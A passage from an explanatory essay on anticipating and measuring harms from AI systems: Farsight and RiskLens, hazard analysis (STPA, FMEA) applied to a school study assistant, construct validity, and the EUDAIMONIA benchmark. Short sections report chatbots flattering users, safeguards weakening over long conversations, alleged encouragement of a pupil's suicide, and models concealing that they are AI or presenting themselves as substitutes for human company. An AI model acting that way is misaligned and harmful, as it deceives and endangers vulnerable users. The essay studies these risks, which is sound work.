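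*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, Farsight, for people who are just starting to build something with a language model. It works inside the program where they write instructions for the model. A small symbol warns of possible risk. Clicking it opens a panel with news reports of related incidents and model-generated examples of possible uses and harms. A further click opens an editable tree that branches from uses to the people affected and then to harms. An earlier study with ten such builders showed a need for this kind of tool. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they normally thought about harms while writing instructions.

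The main study had 42 participants, all from one large technology company. Each first spent up to ten minutes listing, unaided, the harms an email summariser might cause. They then examined a detector of abusive language using Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined two existing resources. Finally, they worked unaided again, on an article summariser. Compared with their first lists, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms on average, those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide listed slightly fewer. Twenty-eight participants also tried a second tool on a maths tutor, which is similar to the study assistant. While using the tools, people listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide.

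Finding more harms helps only if they are worth knowing about. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters per harm. The average scores didn't differ significantly between the tools. Wang and colleagues interpreted this as more harms of the same quality, but the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For damage to a journalist's reputation from a wrong summary, one rater gave the lowest possible severity score and another gave the highest. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality in either direction.

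The change in how participants thought may matter more than the counts. At first most of them started from faults in the software, such as a wrong summary, but afterwards more of them started from a person using it. Participants also disagreed about what counts as harm. For the maths tutor, the tool suggested that pupils who don't use the tutor might feel left behind. Some participants thought this was important, while others objected that an app can't harm someone who isn't using it. The example of the head teacher who cuts the counsellor's hours is a good answer to that objection, because the cut also affects pupils who don't use the app.

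RiskLens works from the opposite end, starting with things that have already gone wrong. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, collected 2,034 documented incidents and 10,443 AI products, and built a system that ranks the incidents by how much they could teach the maker of a given product. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, describes every product and incident on the same eight features, such as type of technology, field of use and target users. The ranking then uses this formula:

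relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β × text similarity + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 if they don't. The *β*s are weights learned from examples, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Type of technology has the largest of the eight weights, 1.178, and the way users interact with the system has the smallest, 0.489. If an incident would otherwise score 0.50, a match on technology raises the score to about 0.76, compared with about 0.62 for a match on interaction.

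Tang and colleagues compared this ranking with a simpler one based only on how similar the descriptions were. A judge preferred the RiskLens recommendation in 86.2% of 246 comparisons, and in 85.3% of 150 comparisons on products that appeared later. For a digital wallet, RiskLens returned a case where users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations, while the simpler method returned a dispute about the images used to train an image generator. The Character AI case would also be useful to the school.

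But the judge was GPT-4o, which had also supplied the relevance scores that RiskLens learned from, so RiskLens may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. A human check on 50 of the comparisons did agree with the judge 86% of the time, although one of the paper's authors did the rating and another verified it.

Tang and colleagues also observed 21 people with AI experience as they used RiskLens. Afterwards, the participants rated their own plans for assessing risk higher on all 11 scales, including clarity and confidence. The study had no control group, so an hour or two of thinking about risk might have had the same effect without RiskLens. More usefully, the participants pointed out what the eight features left out, such as vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and national law. The researchers added 13 features and retrained the system, and the share of comparisons it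 won rose from 86.2% to 91.4%. But they had also rewritten the judge's criteria to reflect the same concerns, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the recommendations improved. In the new version, whether an incident affected a vulnerable group ranks fifteenth of 21 features by weight, though a school would surely put it near the top.

### Treating the future as if it were here

All these methods require people to take imagined events seriously, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks ethicists have been too willing to do so. In *If and Then* (2007), a critique of ethical writing about nanotechnology, Nordmann described a common pattern. A writer begins by saying that if engineers one day build a certain device, we will face a certain problem. A sentence or two later, the writer drops the condition and treats the problem as one we must address now. Nordmann argued that ethical concern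 is scarce, and that people can waste it on things that may never happen while neglecting what is already going on.

This is easy to do with the study assistant. *If* assistants come to understand teenagers better than their parents do, we will have to decide whether assistants should have a say in a child's care. An evaluator could spend a month on that question while nobody checks who reads the self-harm alerts. A Farsight participant made a similar complaint about being shown harms without any suggestion of how to address them, saying that "people have an empathy quota".

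Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that a rule against speculation would leave new science without ethical guidance while guidance could still affect it, and would rule out some of the most important work ethicists do. Roache argued that attention should go where it can do the most good, whether the problem is present or future. Armin Grunwald conceded in 2010 that speculation about remote technologies is a poor basis for practical decisions, but argued that it can still serve as exploratory philosophy, which clarifies what people hope for and fear before anyone has to make a decision.

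Roache is right that a ban on speculation would go too far. Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason, since any statement about a new technology's effects is speculative while the technology is still easy to change. But an evaluator who rejects the ban can still forget that a harm depends on an "if". The remedy is to keep the condition attached to each entry and check it against the product. For example, evaluators can check whether the assistant keeps notes between conversations, and if the developer removes the memory feature, they can delete the entries that depend on it.

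Gabriel and colleagues partly answer Nordmann's objection by tying their speculation to evidence. The objection also has less force against foresight about chatbots than it had against foresight about nanotechnology, because the future in question is much nearer. Teenagers, for example, already confide in chatbots. The objection has more force against predictions of long chains of events, where the condition stated in the first step leaves several others unstated.

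### Blind spots that experts share

Another objection is that forecasts of harm depend on who makes them. Barnett and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts' forecasts lean towards what they would like the technology to do. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) warns that experts' biases can distort their picture of the future, and that language models also have biases from their training data. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that mainly subject experts produced their own book, that it probably has blind spots, and that methods involving the public would help.

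Reusing a taxonomy spreads such blind spots. *The AI risk repository* started from the Weidinger taxonomy, partly because it was among the most cited, and then adapted it. The brainstorming tool with the CV example sorts its suggestions into the same taxonomy's six areas. If the taxonomy doesn't cover a harm, both the database and the tool are less likely to include it, at least at first. When a developer consults all three and finds that they agree, the agreement may come from their shared source.

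Adding members of the public helps, but they share blind spots too. Many of the chatbot stories were about losing jobs, a topic widely covered in the news, and Kieslich and colleagues suspect that some writers were influenced by that debate. The public also can't be expected to foresee harms with technical causes. The best reason for combining groups is that their errors are likely to differ. Inviting people to suggest harms also gives them less influence than letting them help define how evaluators measure those harms.

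### Predictions against the record

Enough time has passed to compare some predictions with events. The comparison works best when predictions and incidents are labelled the same way. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) does this to compare companies' statements about AI risk with 1,901 incidents, using a codebook that labels both by the type of harm and by which of the three layers it belongs to. The foresight literature has no comparable labelling system. Its predictions are also hard to test because its lists rarely give probabilities, and a catalogue with 21 broad headings will match almost any harmful incident.

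**Emotional dependence** is the harm that was predicted most successfully. The 2023 taxonomy named it, and the 2024 book explained how it could happen. In a 2025 experiment by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 981 people used a chatbot over four weeks, and those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence. The researchers didn't control how much people used it, so lonely people may have used it more. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which was more than a million people out of roughly 800 million. The prediction about withdrawn products also proved correct. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested as though they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored it for paying customers.

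This success deserves somewhat less credit because the predictions extrapolated from known cases, which is easier than predicting something new. People had confided in ELIZA in the 1960s, and Gabriel and colleagues cite users who had already become attached to chatbots or disoriented by them.

**Loss of skills** came up often among the lay writers, one of whom expected people to get "more dumb" through not needing their brains. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested something close to this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that neither group could use a chatbot for. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm. The writers were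 right about the danger, but they attributed it to any use of AI, when it depended heavily on the chatbot's design.

Predictions correctly listed **privacy** as a risk but were often wrong about the cause. The 2021 catalogue concentrated on models that repeat personal details from their training data or infer private facts about people. In the summer of 2025, conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by link appeared in Google's search results because of a sharing option that many of them had apparently misunderstood. OpenAI removed the option. Tests of the model's memory would not have found this problem, because the model did not disclose the conversations, but an evaluator who followed a user through the steps of sharing one might have noticed it.

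The forecasts about **election disinformation** were overstated, at least for 2024. The 2021 catalogue predicted that language models would make disinformation cheaper and more effective, and it was right about the cost. Many commentators went further and expected large amounts of AI-generated falsehoods to disrupt the 2024 elections. Meta later reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. That figure covers one company's platforms, one year and the models of the time, so it doesn't show that the danger has passed.

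In RiskLens's data, Tang and colleagues' first collection has 346 incidents from the 18 months to October 2024, and the next 20 months added 1,688. Some of that growth may come from better reporting, but the products also changed. Autonomous agents rose from 1% of the products in the first set to 18% in the later one, so a list of harms written for chatbots in 2023 already covers a smaller share of what people use.

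The lists mostly missed how separate risks would combine over a long conversation. They had entries for dependence, and Gabriel and colleagues warned about assistants that serve users' short-term preferences. But neither Weidinger taxonomy has an entry for safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on, which OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 could happen with ChatGPT. A few months earlier, the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too readily. Also in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork, and that it encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility.

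## Analysing hazards across the whole system

Evaluators usually list possible harms one at a time, so their lists don't show how a sensible alert rule, a kind reply and a counsellor's working hours could together leave a pupil without help. Safety engineers have methods for finding such combinations before anyone gets hurt, and researchers have recently tried these methods on AI systems.

### From failing parts to unsafe interactions

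In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) compare the traditional practice of checking components separately to weighing an object piece by piece and adding up the results. This works for weight because a bolt weighs the same on the bench as in the engine. It also works for reliability, provided parts fail independently and behave the same alone as together. An engineer can then trace a chain of failures, such as moisture corroding a tank until the weakened metal bursts, estimate how likely each step is, and put a barrier somewhere along the chain.

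Software often breaks these assumptions. In the following two failures, every part did what its designers had specified. The Mars Polar Lander was supposed to cut its descent engines when sensors in its legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In the other case, a rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. A ferry then carried the cars with their engines off, and nobody could drive them ashore.

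Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system because of cases like these. Nobody could have found the ferry problem by inspecting the car. In slides on *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), Leveson describes a shift from preventing component failures to enforcing constraints on how the whole system behaves. Air traffic control already works this way. Airlines that each flew faultlessly would still cause chaos if they all tried to land at Heathrow at the same time, so a controller keeps the planes apart.

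This claim is easy to overstate. Failed brakes are dangerous in any car, and Leveson's model of accidents still includes component failure as one cause among several.

### The four steps, applied to the study assistant

Leveson built a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on this idea. It has four steps, which analysts repeat as they learn more. To apply it to the study assistant, suppose the school has a staff member on duty until midnight whose phone receives alerts from the assistant.

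The analyst starts by asking the people involved what they could not accept losing. At the school, they might name three losses:

- L1: A pupil dies or is seriously hurt.
- L2: A pupil's private troubles reach people who have no part in helping.
- L3: A pupil loses touch with friends or family.

The analyst then looks for hazards. STPA uses the word more narrowly than usual, for a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. It must also be a state that the designers can influence and never want to occur. "Aircraft in flight" doesn't qualify, because flying is what aircraft are for. Similarly, "the assistant is open at night" doesn't qualify if the school wants pupils to have it at night. These do:

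- H1: A pupil has told the assistant something that suggests danger, and no adult who can help knows. (L1)
- H2: A pupil's disclosure goes to the wrong person. (L1, L2)
- H3: A pupil turns to the assistant in place of the people around them. (L1, L3)

Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H1, the constraint is that an adult who can help must learn of any such disclosure within a time limit, which the counsellor would have to set.

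In the second step, the analyst draws who controls whom, and what information comes back. Thomas (2018) describes the basic loop. A controller, which can be a person or a machine, acts on some process according to its current picture of that process, and feedback keeps the picture up to date. Part of the school's diagram, written as a table, might look like this:

| Controller | Acts on | Control action | Feedback |
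|---|---|---|---|
| Head teacher | Counsellor | Sets working hours | Number of pupils who visit |
| Developer | Assistant | Sets the rule for alerts | Alert counts, pupils' ratings |
| Assistant | Duty adult | Sends an alert that the adult must answer | Confirmation that the adult has read it |
| Assistant | Pupil | Keeps the pupil company until an adult takes over | The pupil's messages |
| Duty adult | Pupil | Phones the pupil or arranges help | What the pupil says |

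One weak point is that the head teacher's only feedback is the number of visits, which falls if pupils are happier but also if they confide in the assistant instead.

In the third step of STPA, analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. The fourth applies only to actions that continue over time, so the last row of the next table uses the assistant's conversation with the pupil instead of the alert.

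| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant comforts a distressed pupil and sends no alert | H1 |
| Given wrongly | It alerts a parent whom the pupil has just described as violent | H2 |
| Given at the wrong time | It sends the alert at half past midnight, when the duty phone is off | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It ends the conversation once it has sent an alert, before anyone has phoned the pupil | H1 |

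In the fourth step, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. The unsafe action in the first row can happen without any component failing. Suppose the developer wants to avoid needless alerts, so the assistant sends one only if a pupil still seems to be at risk when the conversation ends. At eleven at night, a 15-year-old writes that everyone would be better off without her. The assistant replies warmly and well, and after forty minutes she says she feels better and is going to bed. Her estimated risk falls below the threshold, so the assistant doesn't alert the duty adult, who has answered every alert that term within ten minutes. The pupil gives the conversation five stars, and the same thing happens again on Thursday.

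The analyst can find several causes here. The rule treats a better mood as the end of the danger. Nobody tells the assistant how the pupil was the next morning. The developer sees only ratings and alert counts, and both look excellent. In a second kind of scenario, the assistant acts correctly but the action has no effect, for example because the duty phone is on silent.

Each cause suggests a requirement. The developer could base alerts on the most worrying thing a pupil has said, however the conversation ends. That would also produce more alerts about pupils who were in no danger, which makes L2 more likely. STPA doesn't determine how to balance the two risks, but it does give evaluators a specific conversation to test, in which a pupil discloses something serious and then cheers up.

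### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is older and starts from the parts. The analyst lists what each component or step is supposed to do, how it could fail, and the effect and cause of each failure. Three scores from 1 to 10 follow, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and the analyst multiplies them:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

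Suppose the study assistant's filter could miss a message about self-harm. With a severity of 10, a likelihood of 2 and a detection score of 9, this failure scores 10 × 2 × 9 = 180. A wrong date in a history answer might score 2 × 8 × 3 = 48. The team would work on the filter first, and most people would agree with that choice.

If the school then starts checking the filter's logs every night, the detection score might drop to 2, which would reduce the missed message's overall score to 40. The missed message would then rank below the wrong date, although a pupil could still die before anyone reads the log. A team that uses these scores should therefore also consider severity separately.

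FMEA is good at finding broken parts, such as a filter that misses messages or a server that goes down. It would probably not find the case of the pupil who cheers up, because the assistant is working as intended when it comforts her. An imaginative analyst could add that case, but nothing in the procedure prompts it. STPA does prompt it, because the analyst must consider, for every action, what would happen if nobody took it. However, STPA does not rank its results by likelihood.

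### Trying the methods on AI systems

Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at McGill University, has led much of the work on using these methods for AI. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, reports interviews with 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer explained both methods and asked for their first reactions.

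Participants liked the structure, since much of their existing work was improvised. They noticed that FMEA has no systematic way to analyse what happens between a person and the system, and many liked that STPA starts from people and what they could lose. Their doubts were mostly about their employers. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Participants formed these opinions within about an hour and had not used the methods on a product, so their opinions are better evidence of whether companies would adopt the methods than of whether the methods work.

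In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both methods to text-to-image tools, after holding workshops with 15 artists and interviewing eight people who build or evaluate such tools. They analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and an artist's use of the result.

For the training data, FMEA identified 22 possible failures, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences, and STPA identified 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods identified a problem that the researchers had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove foreign-language text could also remove new English words or words used mainly by particular social groups, and the tool might then work poorly for artists from those groups. Only STPA showed that the ethics team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team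 to use them.

STPA revealed the delay because its diagram included both teams as controllers, whereas the FMEA listed only the steps of the filtering. This is an advantage of STPA, but the study did not compare the methods fairly. The same lead author did all six analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced another, and none of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

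In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) later adapted STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They based it on the image tools and two medical systems. One medical system, in the Netherlands, predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies before doctors suspect it. The other, in Canada, learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin.

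PHASE keeps the four steps largely intact, with some additions. It includes losses such as privacy and creativity alongside injury. It also allows for changes in who controls whom. If doctors may ignore the infection warning, it is only information, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the software partly controls them. The school's table lists the alert as a control action because the duty adult must answer it. PHASE also covers systems whose abilities change. For example, the study assistant's developer might release an update in November that pupils talk to for much longer, while the alert rule still reflects September's conversations.

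An accuracy check of the model alone could miss the risk that a doctor misdiagnoses a baby by trusting an imperfect infection warning too much. This risk was a prediction, because doctors were not yet using the system for diagnosis. The lead author checked the hazards against published research and with experts, which helps to remove implausible ones but can't show how many the analysis missed. Students on a graduate course also tried an early version of PHASE, and their feedback helped to improve the instructions.

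### A lighter method for workplace tools

Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) offers organisations that adopt a chatbot a set of questions as an alternative to control diagrams, which few of them will draw. The British government team that produced it had built Assist, a generative AI tool for civil servants who work in communications, and wanted to anticipate problems caused by ordinary behaviour, such as a rushed analyst pasting an unchecked answer into a briefing.

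The toolkit sorts these problems into six categories:

- quality assurance
- using the tool for unsuitable tasks
- people's perceptions and emotions
- workflow and organisation
- ethics
- loss of human connection and over-reliance on technology

A mixed group of staff works through the questions, lists possible risks, and ranks them by likelihood and severity. The group then plans how to reduce and monitor the risks, and meets regularly to review the list. For Assist, the team began with over 100 possible risks and narrowed them to 33. Each member looked after one category, and the team met for 45 minutes every fortnight.

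According to the toolkit, a person overseeing an AI system needs relevant expertise, enough time, and the authority to object. The duty adult for the study assistant might have the time and authority but no training in recognising a pupil at risk.

Some of the questions fit the school well, such as whether reducing access to humans could have unintended consequences and whether assumptions about the tool could create pressure to cut staff. A head teacher who answered both honestly might reconsider halving the counsellor's hours. But the questions don't trace an alert from the assistant to the duty phone, so a group could discuss over-reliance without noticing that the phone is switched off at midnight. The toolkit is also meant for organisations introducing tools for their staff, and its evidence is the team's own account of one such tool. A school could reasonably use it for the teachers'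 side of the scheme and keep STPA for the few situations where a pupil could come to serious harm.

### Labour, judgement and missing probabilities

STPA takes a lot of work. Each of the six image-tool analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, on top of the interviews and workshops. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) advises that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Leveson and Thomas maintain that STPA costs much less than older methods and that, in every comparison made, it has found everything those methods found and more. They are promoting their own method, though, and a comparison with older hazard analyses is of little use to a developer who currently does none. The practical approach is to start small, and PHASE suggests a first diagram with only four or five control actions, which gives at most 20 combinations to consider in the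 third step.

The result also depends on who does the analysis. STPA doesn't require the analyst to include the pupil's friends, who are hard to include anyway because they influence her without controlling her. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists. They also point out that a written list of losses makes omissions visible, so a parent who reads the school's list can object that it doesn't mention learning.

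General-purpose assistants are harder to analyse. Several people in the 2022 interviews asked how either method could work for a model with no fixed use, and one researcher noted that a large model has no internal boundaries between its functions. PHASE's solution is to analyse a specific use. "Use of the image tool" is too vague, but "making a storyboard for a client's video" involves identifiable people making identifiable decisions. The school could similarly analyse "a pupil mentions a personal problem after school hours". This works for uses that someone has thought of, but each new use needs more hours of analysis, and pupils drift from one use to another, as when a question about probability homework turns into a conversation about parents shouting.

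STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that failure rates make sense for parts that fail at random, and that software and people don't fail that way. As an example of how badly such estimates can mislead, they cite a manufacturer's calculation that a type of aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

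The defence is only partly convincing for language models. Their replies usually involve random sampling, so a developer can run 200 test conversations in which a pupil discloses something and then cheers up, and count how often the assistant sends no alert. The rate would apply only to that version of the assistant and conversations like those in the test, but it would be far better than a guess. A school with a limited budget also needs to know which problems are common. STPA can help evaluators decide what to count, but they need other methods to do the counting.

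### Automating the analysis

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that even a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. They therefore used GPT-4o for the third and fourth steps. People still define the losses and hazards and draw the diagram. The model receives an image of the diagram, the lists and some examples, then proposes 50 items at a time. An engineer removes those that don't fit the system.

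They checked how many proposals an engineer would accept as valid, and how accurately the model linked each item to the right hazards and losses. They report high accuracy, whereas two earlier studies found that about half of the outputs, or fewer, were correct. Current models are much stronger than any of those tested, so the old error rates are probably out of date, and the design of the check now matters more. The test case came from the *STPA Handbook*, freely available since 2018, so GPT-4o may have seen the answers in training. An acceptance rate also leaves out hazards that the model never proposed.

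*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to make omissions less likely. The program creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Eight automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording, missing links and references to unverified safety standards. If any errors remain, the program won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason.

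The program can also compare analyses from different models. The first version found total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching by words raised agreement, and matching by meaning raised it by a further 43 to 61 percentage points. Agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness, since they may have learned from the same examples.

Tetteh and colleagues also ran STPA on their own kind of tool and turned the results into 29 rules for it. The 21 rules that concern the content of an analysis raised the average safety score on a set of adversarial tests from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. In early trials, stronger rules also seemed to make the tool identify more hazards in AI safety tools like itself, but this effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with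 the randomness removed. In the repeated test, the version with no rules identified the most hazards.

None of these checks compares the hazards a tool lists with accidents that later happened. Filling every slot also does not guarantee a complete analysis, because in this program the language model itself draws up the list of controllers. If it leaves out the head teacher, the program will still fill every slot, but the report will contain nothing about the counsellor's hours.

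## Turning a harm into a measurement, and who defines it

After a hazard analysis, the school has a list of things to count. Some are easy to count, because the duty phone either receives an alert or doesn't. But the school also wants to prevent pupils from losing touch with friends and family, and no log records emotional dependence, so somebody has to decide what would count as evidence of it.

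Weidinger and colleagues divide a directed evaluation, one meant to answer a particular question, into four steps: choosing a target, operationalising it, taking the measurement and judging the result. Operationalising means choosing an observable measure to stand for a construct, something nobody can observe directly, such as dependence or bias.

### Value judgements at each step

Choosing what to measure requires a judgement about which harms matter most. If the developer has money for only one study and spends it on errors in chemistry answers, it has ranked those errors above dependence. The developer may not notice that it has made this judgement, especially if a chemistry test already exists and a dependence test doesn't.

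The next step is to choose a measure. Suppose the developer counts pupils as dependent if they spend more than two hours a day with the assistant. That would include a pupil cramming for exams but miss one who sends a single message at bedtime and can't sleep until the reply arrives. Lowering the limit to one minute would catch the second pupil, but it would also count many pupils who aren't dependent. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case, which statistics alone can't determine.

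The developer's choices shape the measurement, including whom to study, in which language, and who rates the results. Somebody must also judge whether the result is acceptable. If 3% of pupils count as dependent, that judgement depends on what those pupils would do without the assistant, and a company that wants to renew its contract has a reason to call 3% low. Weidinger and colleagues argue that thresholds for acceptable harm need to come from legitimate sources, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that centres on the people affected.

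These choices don't make the result arbitrary. If the developer writes them down, a parent who disagrees with the two-hour limit can still trust the count.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. One item in StereoSet, a set of tests for stereotypes in language models, has almost none. It opens with "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon" and tests which of two sentences the model rates as more likely to come next. In one, an exchange student excels in art shows and plays, and in the other, the student is the star of the football team. StereoSet labels the sentence about the art student a stereotype and files the item under race.

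Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, ask what racial stereotype this could capture. Norwegian is a nationality, Norwegians are not a historically disadvantaged group, the opening sentence is about food, and neither continuation has anything to do with it. Yet a model that prefers the art student gets a point for racial stereotyping. (Weidinger and colleagues retell the case as a word pair, "Norwegian" and "salmon", that counted as a stereotype. The real item is odder, but the mistake is the same.)

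Blodgett and colleagues checked samples from four benchmarks against a list of such problems. Depending on the benchmark, between 0% and 58% of the tests had none of them. The list includes typing errors, but ignoring those and similar slips only raises the range to between 7% and 59%. One test compares a bet on a Scottish horse with a bet on an American horse.

Bad items can also make a model look less biased than it is. On StereoSet, an ideal model prefers the stereotype 50% of the time. Suppose a model prefers it in 80% of the meaningful items and picks at random in the rest. If half the items are meaningless, the model scores 65%, which is closer to the ideal than 80%.

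A test can also be reliable without being valid. Bathroom scales that always read three kilos too heavy, for example, give consistent but wrong results. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, distinguishes random from systematic measurement error. The scales' error is systematic, so repeated weighing doesn't remove it.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking from the social sciences to computing, and divided construct validity into seven components. Suppose the school writes a short questionnaire on dependence. The components then become questions about it:

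| Component | Question about the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look plausible to someone who knows teenagers, such as the counsellor? |
| Content validity | Does it cover every relevant aspect, including neglected friends as well as hours of use? |
| Convergent validity | Do its scores agree with other measures of dependence? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else, such as exam stress? |
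| Predictive validity | Do high scorers see less of their friends next term? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores fit what psychologists already know about dependence? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once the school acts on the scores? |

Convergent and discriminant validity lend themselves to numbers. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the simplest mathematical model that expresses them is the latent factor model, which treats each test score as a mixture:

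score = λ × construct + error

Here λ measures how strongly the test reflects the construct. If the scores are on a standard scale and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs, so tests with λs of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Suppose the questionnaire and the counsellor's own ratings of the same pupils correlate at only 0.1. Then at least one has a λ below 0.32, which means the construct accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in its scores.

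A high correlation is less informative than a low one, since the questionnaire and the counsellor might agree because both respond to general unhappiness. The school could check for this by also giving pupils a standard mood questionnaire, which would test the first questionnaire's discriminant validity.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

The salmon item comes from one older benchmark. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts read those that remained. The experts recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, the task it set, how it scored the answers, and what its makers concluded.

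About 22% of the papers didn't define what their benchmark was meant to measure. Of those that did, 47.8% defined something whose meaning is contested, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose the study assistant misses an alert in 20 of 200 test conversations, and in 14 of 200 after an update. The failure rate has dropped from 10% to 7%, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −2.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so the update may have made no difference or made things slightly worse.

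The reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other. On 46 papers that two of them read, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without a conference paper, so it is indirect evidence about the tests a developer runs before launch. A benchmark with no written definition may still be a good one, but a school reading the score has no way to tell whether it is.

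### Three measures of emotional dependence

The school therefore has to define emotional dependence before it can test for it. Suppose it decides that pupils are emotionally dependent if they turn to the assistant in place of people and would find it hard to stop. Heavy use alone wouldn't count. Even this definition involves a judgment, since someone might argue that a shy pupil who rehearses difficult conversations with a chatbot is doing something sensible.

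Weidinger and colleagues propose operationalising each harm separately at all three layers of evaluation. For dependence, this could look as follows:

| Layer | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | In test conversations with a lonely pupil, the share of replies that offer the assistant as a substitute for friends or give a reason to keep chatting | Whether any real pupil becomes attached, which can happen even if every reply is faultless |
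| Human interaction | Over a term, whether pupils say they would struggle to stop, and whom they last told about a problem | Pupils who hide their use or leave the study, and whether the assistant caused the change |
| Systemic impact | In several schools, visits to the counsellor and attendance at clubs before and after the assistant arrives | Which pupils changed, and why |

The systemic measure is also rather imprecise. If 12 pupils out of 800 stop going to clubs, attendance across the school drops by 1.5 percentage points, but a wet winter might cause the same drop. The capability measure is precise and available before the first day of term, but it describes only the assistant.

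The school would learn most if the measures disagreed. If no replies are flagged as bad but pupils say they can't stop, the cause may be a product feature, such as the memory or the all-night availability, or the list of bad replies may be incomplete.

### From stated principles to 3,147 checks

A measure much like the one in the capability row already exists. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a written code for conversational AI down into yes-or-no questions.

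The code has three principles: a chatbot should be open about not being human, it should protect relationships between people, and it should not prolong conversations for their own sake. Each principle leads to specific requirements. The second, for instance, requires that a chatbot not present itself as a replacement for human company when a user is distressed. The researchers searched WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for opening messages that could lead a model to break a requirement. They kept 322 of these and added 647 rewritten variants. Most messages can trigger several violations, and each possible violation is checked separately, for a total of 3,147 checks. An LLM judge decides whether each reply passes.

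The first release, in May 2026, covered 22 models, and a revision that autumn covered 26. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the fewest violations, failing 13.8% of its checks. Nineteen months earlier, Grok 3 had failed 67.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, although both score higher than Grok 4.7 on general ability. Giving a model more time to think made no real difference. Across all the models, the most common failures were not disclosing that they were AI to users who seemed to treat them as a person, and offering themselves in place of human relationships (63% each).

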